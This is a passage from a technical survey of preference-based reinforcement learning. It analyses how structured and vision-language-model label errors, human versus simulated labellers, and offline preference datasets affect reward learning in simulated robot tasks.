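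| Feature magnitude | Clips that differ in the size of the torques or, on Meta-World, in how far the gripper moves |
| Margin | Clips to which the current reward model gives nearly equal totals |
| Three mixtures | Clips that score high on margin combined with one of the three kinds above |
| Adversarial | Clips on which a wrong label would best escape RIME's filter |

Margin errors change during training because they depend on the reward model's uncertainty. Adversarial errors are a stress test, since placing them requires knowing both the correct labels and the model's predictions.

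The published formula for feature-magnitude errors can't be the whole procedure. It flips a pair's label with probability $N$ when the clips are in one order and $1-N$ when they are in the other, so with clips in random order it would reverse half of all labels, whatever the intended rate.

The experiments used RIME's set-up with five runs per condition. Label budgets were 1,000 on Walker and Cheetah, 4,000 on Quadruped, 20,000 on Button Press and Sweep Into, and 80,000 on Hammer. The table shows RIME's average return and standard deviation at a flip rate of 10%. An arrow marks a return that is lower than with random flips, if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

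| Kind of error | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Hammer | Button Press | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 848 ± 99 | 652 ± 84 | 575 ± 270 | 4,058 ± 824 | 3,806 ± 115 | 3,467 ± 1,219 |
| Distance | 777 ± 139 | 585 ± 81 | 443 ± 134 | 1,378 ± 1,176 ↓ | 3,257 ± 170 ↓ | 1,587 ± 1,650 |
| Feature magnitude | 905 ± 98 | 642 ± 65 | 568 ± 168 | 3,369 ± 1,808 | 3,599 ± 135 ↓ | 2,388 ± 2,066 |
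| Margin | 918 ± 65 | 550 ± 222 | 460 ± 240 | 2,568 ± 883 ↓ | 3,215 ± 161 ↓ | 2,399 ± 2,031 |
| Distance and margin | 762 ± 134 | 562 ± 89 | 326 ± 179 | 1,748 ± 1,048 ↓ | 3,232 ± 177 ↓ | 2,430 ± 1,569 |
| Adversarial | 898 ± 84 | 565 ± 151 | 508 ± 228 | 2,231 ± 693 ↓ | 3,069 ± 196 ↓ | 1,416 ± 1,827 |

### Are structured errors worse than random ones?

Li and colleagues conclude that RIME handles structured errors less well than random ones. They rely mainly on results at a flip rate of 10%, where 20 of the 24 structured conditions on the Control Suite had a lower mean return than random flips.

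None of those 24 differences is significant on its own. The largest is on Quadruped, where the mean return is 575 with random flips and 326 with the mixture of distance and margin (t of about 1.7, 95% interval for the difference −94 to 592). The count is also weaker evidence than it looks because all eight conditions on a task share the same five reference runs. Pooling the eight kinds of structured error gives 40 runs per task, and their mean return is below the reference mean by 10 points on Walker, 77 on Cheetah and 111 on Quadruped. None of these three differences is distinguishable from zero, and on Quadruped the standard error of the reference mean alone is 121.

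The Meta-World results, in the paper's appendix, are much stronger. Nine of 15 structured conditions at a flip rate of 10% were significantly worse than random flips, including all five on Button Press, where runs varied so little that even a difference of 207 points was significant.

Higher flip rates gave clearer results on Cheetah too. At 40%, RIME averaged 309 with random flips, 2 with margin errors and 0.04 with the mixture of distance and margin errors. On Walker, random flips sometimes did more harm. At 40%, RIME averaged 360 with distance errors and 120 with random flips, a difference with a 95% interval of about 31 to 450. Li and colleagues explain that similar trajectories usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does less harm to the reward model. Adversarial errors also gave higher returns than random flips at every rate on Walker, so an attack on the filter's rule doesn't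 always work.

On Hammer, distance errors were far more harmful than random flips, with returns of 1,378 and 4,058 respectively. This is probably because a small difference in position can separate touching an object from missing it in manipulation tasks, so similarity between raw states poorly predicts similarity in reward.

The claim that mixtures are the hardest kind has better support. The lowest return came from one of the three mixtures in 10 of the 12 combinations of Control Suite task and flip rate, compared with four or five expected by chance. However, Li and colleagues tried several weightings for the mixture with feature magnitude and report what they call the optimum for each condition. If that means the most damaging weighting, the reported results exaggerate this mixture's effect. Without this mixture, one of the other two still had the lowest return in eight of the 12.

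### RIME, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF compared

Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, RUNE (which adds an exploration bonus) and SURF (which labels extra pairs with its own reward model), none of which has protection against wrong labels. These methods were less sensitive than RIME to the kind of error. At a flip rate of 10% on the Control Suite, structured errors gave a lower mean than random flips in 18 of 21 conditions for RIME, compared with 14 for PEBBLE, 13 for RUNE and 12 for SURF. Chance alone would give 10 or 11.

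Button Press at a flip rate of 30% suggests why.

| Kind of error | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2,782 ± 499 | 259 ± 143 |
| Feature magnitude | 3,477 ± 275 | 290 ± 207 |
| Distance | 1,306 ± 219 | 744 ± 567 |
| Distance and margin | 1,124 ± 325 | 513 ± 186 |
| Margin | 865 ± 604 | 518 ± 396 |

Of the five types of label error, random flips reduce PEBBLE's return the most. RIME's filter removes most of their effect, so its return drops sharply by comparison when errors fall on pairs where the filter can't find them. RIME handles errors tied to torque or movement well, perhaps because they fall on clips that differ conspicuously. Structured errors therefore seem to do much of their harm by removing the advantage RIME gets from its filter, which methods without a filter don't have.

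The most harmful kind of label error also depends on the task. For PEBBLE, the mixture of margin and feature magnitude did more harm than random flips in 11 of 12 Control Suite conditions, which Li and colleagues describe as a consistent pattern. On Meta-World, it did more harm in only 3 of 12.

In their overall comparison, Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. They think RIME is weak here because its filter was designed for random errors and may not work on other kinds. They describe RUNE as the steadiest method, without explaining why, and SURF as often the worst, probably because labelling pairs with a faulty reward model multiplies the model's errors.

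The final returns in their tables are kinder to RIME. Over the 28 structured conditions on each task, the highest mean belonged to these methods:

| Task | RIME | RUNE | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 4 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Walker | 15 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 20 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Total of 84 | 39 | 23 | 14 | 8 |

In 45 of the 84 conditions, at least one of the three unprotected methods beat RIME, but a user could not have known in advance which one. Across all three tasks, RIME still came first more often than any other single method. Its weakness on Cheetah also appears with random label flips, where Cheng and colleagues found no advantage over PEBBLE.

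On Walker with distance errors, Li and colleagues left the most similar pairs out of RIME's training data. Removing a share of pairs equal to the true flip rate improved on ordinary RIME at every flip rate. Keeping only the least similar half helped at flip rates of 30% and 40%. To use this method, a user would have to know that the labeller confuses similar clips.

### Vision-language models as labellers

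A vision-language model can label clips from a written description of the goal, without a human labeler. Most studies use single images instead of clips, following RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that prompts the model to describe two images and then choose the one closer to the goal.

Li and colleagues tried this with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and on Meta-World's Soccer task. For comparison, they trained agents on labels flipped at random at each model's measured error rate. They ran only one seed for the larger models.

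| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, a random flip rate of 45.8% makes 1,000 labels on near-even pairs only about as useful as seven clean ones, and the agent trained on randomly flipped labels failed completely. The agent trained on the model's labels learned to balance the pole because most of the errors were on images with nearly the same pole angle, while the labels on clearly different angles were mostly right.

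The other rows don't show a general advantage for the models' errors over random flips. Random flips gave the higher return in four of the six comparisons, and no agent solved Soccer. Li and colleagues also observe that learning on CartPole was fastest with the smallest model, and suggest that noisier teachers can be more effective. This is weak evidence because each larger model had only one seed, and the smallest model had the lowest final return of the three.

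The model made some errors because it missed a detail. In one Soccer image, the ball was already in the goal but partly hidden, and the model described it as out of view.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how strongly errors depend on similarity. The study took frames from a demonstration of each of four Meta-World tasks and asked five vision-language models which frame showed more progress, with the option to decline to answer.

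| Frames apart | Declined to answer | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

On the closest frames, 100 questions would yield about 15 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. Nearly all the errors are therefore on pairs where they should do the least harm. The frames come from successful demonstrations with steady progress, so accuracy could be lower on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent.

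Accuracy also depends heavily on the model and the task. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 100 image pairs per task. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 50% on CartPole and 55% on Soccer, close to the accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91% and 87%. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, scored 7% on Drawer Open, which is too low to be chance. It ranked almost every pair backwards, so more of its labels would only have reinforced the wrong order.

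In Chen and colleagues' tests on six control and manipulation tasks, labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash were accurate enough for both their method and RL-VLM-F to reach a 100% success rate on every task, over three seeds. However, the researchers scored the best checkpoint of each run on five episodes, which favours high scores and makes it impossible to tell the methods apart.

A model's labels can also depend on the order of the images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed a 16-billion-parameter model every pair from a set of 100 images in both orders. On four Meta-World tasks, it chose the second image 81% to 94% of the time, and its accuracy was 48% to 59%. This error doesn't depend on what the images show. Shuffling the order makes the error act much like random flips, and showing each pair in both orders would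 expose it.

### Choosing pairs the labeller can judge

These results affect which pairs are worth asking a vision-language model to label. The pairs on which the reward model is least certain tend to be close ones, which the vision-language model often declines to judge or gets wrong.

SPEAR trains a small network to predict the probability that the model will answer and multiplies it by the expected information from the answer. Wu and colleagues compared four selection rules on Drawer Open, using a simulated labeller with error and refusal rates fitted to those of the five real models.

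| Selection rule | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 14 ± 16% |
| Most uncertain | 21 ± 19% |
| Easiest to tell apart | 70 ± 24% |
| Both combined | 81 ± 13% |

Most of the gain comes from avoiding pairs that the labeller can't judge. Combining the rules adds another 11 points, well within the spread between runs.

With real model labels, the full method averaged 89% over six tasks and five seeds, and RL-VLM-F averaged 65%. Part of that gap comes from a starting reward that the vision-language model writes as code to guide early exploration. With labels from the true reward, PEBBLE averaged only 51% in the same experiments, so better labels can't explain the whole gap.

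In a test without the starting reward, SPEAR needed 960 questions to reach a 30% success rate on Drawer Open, and RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The model answered almost the same number for each method, 676 and 729, so SPEAR's saving came mainly from asking fewer questions that the model declined to answer.

### Adding a few trusted labels

Another approach keeps the fast labeller but sends doubtful cases to a better one. ROVED, the method in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), uses a small model to score how well each image matches the task description, then labels the segment with the higher total score as preferred. This takes under 0.009 seconds, while a large vision-language model takes about five seconds per question.

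ROVED then applies RIME's rules to these labels, but sends some of the pairs that RIME would discard to a trusted labeller, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. The trusted answers also train two small layers added to the scoring model, so its labels improve over time.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks with five seeds. On most tasks it matched PEBBLE's success rate with half as many trusted labels, and on Drawer Open with a fifth as many. The scoring model on its own did not learn the tasks. When they reused a scoring model already adapted to a related task, ROVED with 2,500 trusted labels matched PEBBLE with 25,000.

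The results appear mainly as learning curves and cover only a few label budgets per task, so the savings are approximate. No accuracy is given for the scoring model's labels, so it is unclear how many errors get past the filter. If the scoring model made the same mistake consistently and the reward model learned it, the wrong labels would pass the filter and never reach the trusted labeller. The 250 trusted labels that ROVED collects at the start offer some protection against this. Without the added layers, success rose at first and then fell, which suggests that uncorrected errors build up.

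### Ranking several images at once

A vision-language model can also rank several images in one query. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model released in 2026, ranks three, four or five images by progress towards the goal. The reward model learns from the whole ranking through the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining image:

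$$P[\sigma^{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \sigma^{(K)}] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp \hat r(\sigma^{(j)})}$$

If three images have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise preferences, but they aren't independent, because misjudging one image can make as many as four of them wrong.

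The table gives success rates after 100,000 steps, with standard errors over five seeds. The oracle baseline does not rely on the model's labels.

| Feedback | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 ± 5% | 39 ± 21% | 38 ± 16% |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 5% | 39 ± 16% | 28 ± 12% |
| Rankings of three | 74 ± 11% | 40 ± 16% | 22 ± 6% |
| Rankings of four | 86 ± 4% | 48 ± 19% | 41 ± 18% |
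| Rankings of five | 81 ± 10% | 54 ± 13% | 26 ± 6% |
| Oracle baseline | 86 ± 10% | 100 ± 0% | 88 ± 8% |

Rankings show no clear advantage over pairs. Their largest lead is 15 points, on Door Close, with a 95% interval of about −47 to 77 when runs are paired by seed. The five Door Close runs trained on pairs had success rates of 0%, 0%, 75%, 20% and 100%. The paper also compares Plackett–Luce with splitting each ranking into pairs. One of nine comparisons was significant before correction for the number of tests (p = 0.045), but not after (p = 0.41).

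*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports no label accuracy, so it is unclear whether the low success rates on Door Close and Button Press come from wrong labels or from too few of them. Each run used only about 728 rankings or pairs. On Drawer Open, cutting this to 182 rankings of three images gave success rates of 0%, 65%, 15%, 85% and 80% across the five seeds. When the program chose images from different stages of the task instead of at random, the success rates for the first three seeds rose to 80%, 100% and 100%. Only three seeds were compared, but the improvement agrees with SPEAR's finding that clearly different images make better questions.

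## Human labellers compared with simulated ones

Most rankings of preference-based methods come from simulated labels. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than the papers' authors.

Human labels could lower every method's return and still leave the ranking as it was. The ranking changes only if people's labels help or hurt one method more than another, so a direct test needs two methods, A and B, each trained with both kinds of label. The quantity to estimate is

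$$(\bar x_{A,\text{human}} - \bar x_{B,\text{human}}) - (\bar x_{A,\text{sim}} - \bar x_{B,\text{sim}})$$

The change in the gap combines four means, so its variance is twice that of a difference between two means. With a standard deviation of 150, detecting a 100-point change takes about 71 runs in each of the four conditions. At 1,400 labels per run and four seconds per label, the human half of that experiment would need about 220 hours of labelling. The largest human study used more labelling time, but all of it was for one method.

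### One method and 2,033 people

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used REED, their extension of PEBBLE, to teach Walker to stand, walk and run. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 labels, collected in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000.

In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips by choosing one clip or answering "equal" or "cannot tell". The researchers used the most common answer as the label and discarded pairs for which it was "cannot tell". The participants gave about 280,000 answers in total.

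A crowd's label is much more reliable than one person's. If each person picked the better clip 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 50 would pick it about 90% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence about the labels a single tired volunteer would give. For comparison, Metcalf and colleagues also trained agents with an error-free simulated labeller. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over the steps in each phase.

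| Phase | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained with human labels and agents trained with simulated labels did equally well while labelling continued. After the last round of labelling, the agents with simulated labels did better on all three tasks, and the agents with human labels hardly improved on the stand task.

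Metcalf and colleagues think that people guide an agent less well once its clips all resemble the target behaviour. But the gap opened just as labelling stopped. Each agent then trained for 310,000 steps on a reward model without new labels to correct it, so any flaw in the human-trained model had time to harm the agent's learning. Collecting labels until the end of training would help separate the two explanations.

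The scoring also favours simulated labels, because the benchmark's reward function both produced those labels and determined every agent's score. An agent that learned something else people wanted would score lower for it. The score can also hide odd behaviour. In the example clip for the walk task, the agent trained on human labels was running, with both feet off the ground.

Human labels led to higher returns at the start. No agent had received any labels before the first round, so both labellers judged identical pairs. After 20,000 steps of training on the resulting rewards, the normalised return was 0.66 with human labels and 0.54 with simulated ones on stand, 0.87 and 0.69 on walk, and 1.01 and 0.96 on run. (The reference agent had also barely trained by then, so 1.01 doesn't mean that the robot could run.) Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to ties, which the crowd declared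 and the simulated labeller never did. This is consistent with B-Pref's results on Quadruped, where a labeller that declared ties led to higher returns than a perfect one.

### What the ten seeds vary

Each figure is an average over ten runs. The runs with human labels differ in which 100 of the round's usable pairs they received. Every round had at least 173 usable pairs, so two runs typically shared 50 to 58 of their 100 labels.

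The spread between such runs shows how much the result depends on which pairs are drawn. All ten runs use one crowd's answers about one sequence of clips per task. A second crowd might judge clips differently, and its first labels would lead the agent to different behaviour and so to different clips. More seeds of the same kind would narrow the error bars without measuring this variation.

The spreads printed beside the normalised returns don't measure variation between runs, because they must include the rise in return as the agent learns. For the walk task with simulated labels, they are 0.28 in the first phase, 0.03 in the second and 0.25 over the whole of training. The first phase makes up only 38% of training, so if the spreads measured how far apart the runs' averages were, the last figure could be at most about 0.13. The spreads therefore can't give a confidence interval for the gap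 between human and simulated labels. The gap of 0.35 on the stand task is large, but it comes from one crowd of labellers. The gap of 0.07 on the run task could easily be different, or absent, with another crowd.

### Agreement between people

Fleiss' kappa measures how far several people agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two people give the same answer, and $P_e$ is how often they would by chance. If $P_e$ is 50%, a kappa of 0.1 means two people agree 55% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 means they agree 72.5% of the time.

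In the Walker experiments, agreement between labellers (kappa) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. People therefore agreed most just before their labels fell behind the simulated ones, which suggests they weren't guessing between clips they couldn't tell apart. They may have shared a standard that differed from the benchmark's. A majority vote removes individual mistakes, but neither it nor a larger crowd would remove a shared difference like that.

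Agreement with the simulated labeller did not predict return well. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulated one on 75% of pairs for walk, 71% for stand and 58% for run, yet the difference in return was smallest on run. Every tie counts as a mismatch, so the 58% match on run doesn't mean that 42% of the labels were reversed. Some of the other mismatches were probably on close pairs, where they do little harm.

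Metcalf and colleagues also trained on subsets of the first-round pairs, using the 100 on which people agreed most, the 100 on which they agreed least, or a random 100.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Pairs on which labellers rarely agreed hurt performance, but pairs with high agreement were no better than randomly drawn pairs on the run task and worse on the other two. People probably agree most when one option is clearly better, and 100 such pairs give a reward model little information about finer distinctions.

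### When people disagree with the benchmark

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a simulated four-rotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their method, REC, builds on Preference PPO. It treats each predicted reward as a bell curve whose width is the disagreement among five reward networks, so predictions about a pair are less confident where the networks differ. It also adds an exploration bonus, as RUNE does. REC reached 88.4% of the return of PPO trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for standard Preference PPO.

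Those two percentages come from 1,000 simulated labels. With three runs per method, the returns were 382 ± 81 for REC and 239 ± 158 for Preference PPO, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −183 to 470. Each return is also the best evaluation during training, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The evidence from Walker-walk is a little stronger (815 ± 43 against 719 ± 9), but the interval there, about −6 to 198, also includes zero, though only just.

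In the human experiment, one person labelled 1,000 pairs in a session of 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the training. This person had also designed the hand-written reward. The labels agreed with that reward on 561 of the 924 pairs that were not ties, or 60.7%.

Merk and colleagues blame the reward. It adds up speed around the circle, distance from the plane of the loop and abruptness of the commands, whereas a viewer judges smoothness, timing and the overall impression. But an agreement rate can't show by itself which side is at fault. Suppose the person picks the clip that is better by their own standard with probability $a$, the reward picks it with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

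$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

The observed agreement of 60.7% could come from a labeller who is always right and a reward that is right 60.7% of the time, from the reverse, or from a labeller and a reward that are each right 73% of the time. Having the labeller judge the same pairs again would help to tell these cases apart, because the two sets of answers would match 100% of the time in the first case, 52% in the second and 61% in the third. Merk and colleagues do not report doing this, and they leave comparisons between several labellers to future work.

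Some evidence suggests that the annotator's disagreement with the reward was not all random error. If it were, 1,000 labels on near-even pairs would be only about as informative as 46 error-free ones. Yet the policy trained on them learned the loop and flew it on a real 220-gram drone. The same procedure also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. Some of the disagreement may still be error, because viewers judge from a single viewpoint and can't see how fast the drone is turning about each axis or how much energy it uses. The annotator also chose the first clip in 56% of the untied pairs, compared with 53% for the reward, so a habit of picking the first clip may explain a little of the disagreement.

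*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared human ratings of filmed episodes with benchmark scores and found faults in both. Raters judged how far the robot had completed its task. On ten Meta-World tasks, the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's score was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.89. The Gym tasks were harder to judge because speed is difficult to estimate by eye. On Assistax, where a robot arm assists a person, raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, often because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, the reward was at fault because it rewarded upright forward movement that raters didn't regard as walking or crawling.

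### What people judge in a clip

An ordinary simulated labeller judges a clip by its partial return, the sum of the true rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. Where each action has a predictable outcome, the regret of a segment is

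$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the return of the best possible policy from state $s$. The probability of preferring one segment to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative regret replacing summed reward.

For example, a robot might lose one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps each. The robot moves two steps closer in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance.

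Human preferences can also conflict with the reward in Walker. A robot that starts upright and falls during the clip may collect more reward than one that is getting up from the floor, but many people would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and partial-return models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short trips by a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The participants had first learned what each kind of square, coin and obstacle was worth. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, against 0.69 for a model that gives each option a 50% chance. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the answers people gave. The regret model describes people's answers better, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

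The regret and partial-return models both led to near-optimal policies with about 180 labels or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 91 labels. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

The regret model also determines the constant added to the reward at each step, which partial return leaves undetermined. Raising the robot's reward from −1 to +1 per step makes avoiding the goal the best policy, and under the regret model the preferences would change too.

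These advantages may be harder to obtain in continuous control. A program can compute the best possible return from every square of a small grid, but for a simulated robot it would have to estimate that return again whenever the reward model changed. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best action, which is doubtful when the action is a set of joint torques for a four-legged robot.

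Methods could rank differently with human labels than with simulated ones if people judge by regret rather than partial return. A simulated labeller that follows partial return favours methods that assume partial return, so a method built on regret could do worse than those methods in simulation but better with human labels.

The standard people apply also depends on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed 39 people each clip's partial return and 43 people its regret, while 42 others saw neither number. Participants were not told to use the numbers, but their preferences moved towards the one they saw. Training people to judge by partial return or by regret had a similar effect, with ten people in each condition. Only the training in partial return carried over to an unfamiliar grid world. Some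 changes to the wording of the question also shifted the answers.

### Do methods keep their order?

Three studies each trained two methods on human feedback. Muslimani and Taylor compared PEBBLE with and without SDP. SDP gives the lowest possible reward to 50,000 transitions from a random policy and trains the reward model on them before anyone labels a clip. *Residual Reward Models* also used PEBBLE as the baseline, on Meta-World's Window Open task. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), participants rated one clip at a time instead of comparing two. The paper compared its own method, R4, which trains the reward model to put clips in the same order as the ratings, with RbRL, an older rating-based method.

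*LEMUR* (2026) presents a method for learning from people with conflicting aims. Two of its authors labelled clips of a Cheetah robot, one preferring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. The experiment was meant only to show that the method can work with human labels.

| Study | People | Feedback | Runs with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslimani and Taylor, 2024 | 16 | Preference labels | 1 per person for each method |
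| *Residual Reward Models*, 2025 | 5 | 400 labels per run | 5 per method |
| Merk and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 1,000 labels | 1 for the loop |
| Kharyal and colleagues, 2026 | 8 | 100 ratings per person and task | 5 per person for each method |
| *LEMUR*, 2026 | 2 | 200 labels each | 1 |

In all three comparisons, the new method either kept the advantage it had shown in simulation or did no worse than the baseline. With simulated labels, SDP significantly improved 23 of 36 combinations of method and task and significantly harmed none. When people gave the labels, each participant labelled one run of each method, so differences between strict and lenient labellers largely cancel out, which makes the design efficient when participants are scarce.

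On Window Open, the residual model learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often, but this result needs more caution because the interface displayed each clip's total true reward above the video "as a soft reference". Seeing the reward probably made the volunteers' answers more like a simulated labeller's, given what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found.

Kharyal and colleagues provide the best evidence on how human labellers differ. Their participants used between 4 and 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. R4 still beat RbRL on both Reacher and Hopper (p < 0.006), and did almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. Seven people rated Reacher clips and six rated Hopper clips, and each person's ratings were used for five runs. Those five runs are not independent evidence about how well the methods would work with another person's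 ratings, so the sample size for that question is the number of people rather than the 35 or 30 runs.

In each study, the researchers tested their own new method, usually against a baseline that it had clearly beaten in simulation. Large advantages seem to remain when humans replace simulated labellers, but nobody has shown that a lead of a few per cent would remain. Studies that compare the two kinds of label for only one method can't show this. In offline training, for example, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones, but only for its own method.

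A cheaper option is to make the simulated labeller behave more like a person. *DAPPER* used an experiment with people to check how different two clips must be before a viewer can state a preference, then set its simulated labeller's thresholds to match. Researchers can run as many seeds as they like with such a labeller, and it gives no answer for roughly the pairs that people can't judge. Its other answers still follow its programmed reward.

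## Learning from fixed preference datasets

An offline agent learns only from recorded behaviour and its preference labels, and researchers use the simulator only to score the trained agent. This approach suits robots for which trial and error would be slow or dangerous, and people can relabel old recordings for a new task.

Many experiments use D4RL, a collection of recordings of the Gym robots, mazes, a robotic hand and a simulated kitchen. For the Gym robots, "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while training a policy to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data.

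### What still differs between runs

Offline runs all train on the same recordings, so exploration can't make their results differ as it does online. The runs still differ in their initial weights and the order in which they sample the data, and they may also differ in which pairs have labels.

The way pairs are chosen for labelling can greatly affect the final score. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 100 crowd labels on Hopper-medium-replay with each of several methods of choosing pairs. On D4RL's scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, randomly chosen pairs led to a score of 42.8 ± 5.3 and pairs chosen by disagreement led to 63.3 ± 8.6. With three runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 38.

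If every run uses the same dataset and labels, the spread between runs doesn't show how much results would vary with different ones. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the same offline algorithm, trained with the true reward, scored 48 on HalfCheetah-medium and 95 on HalfCheetah-medium-expert, so a result on one dataset is a poor guide to the result on another, even for the same robot.

### Good returns without a reward

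Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether D4RL tasks need a reward at all. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained offline agents as usual. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

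$$\max_\pi \sum_{(s,a)} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better the action did than expected from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. If all rewards are zero, all advantages are zero and all weights are 1, so AWR becomes behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions.

The table shows average returns over three seeds for some of the 17 datasets.

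| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Flow-merge-random (traffic control) | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

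On HalfCheetah-medium, removing the reward lowered the return by less than 5%. A constant reward can still guide an agent when a fall ends the episode, which probably explains why it did so much better than zero on Hopper-random.

The reward mattered most in the mazes, where the recordings show a ball travelling to random places, so imitating them would not favour the goal. Shin and colleagues kept the datasets on which the best trivial alternative to the true reward fell short of the true-reward return by at least about 20% of the gap between that return and the worst alternative's. Five qualified: both mazes, Flow-merge, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete. The last two are marginal. The loss on HalfCheetah-random was 20.0%. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used a 25% threshold, which HalfCheetah-random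 would have missed. On Kitchen-complete, the true reward and the zero reward both scored 0.3 to one decimal place.

The study has no error bars, and its results on expert data are weak evidence. AWR learned so little on HalfCheetah-expert, even with the true reward, that its results there can't show whether the reward is needed. It earned only 468, about a ninth of its return on HalfCheetah-medium.

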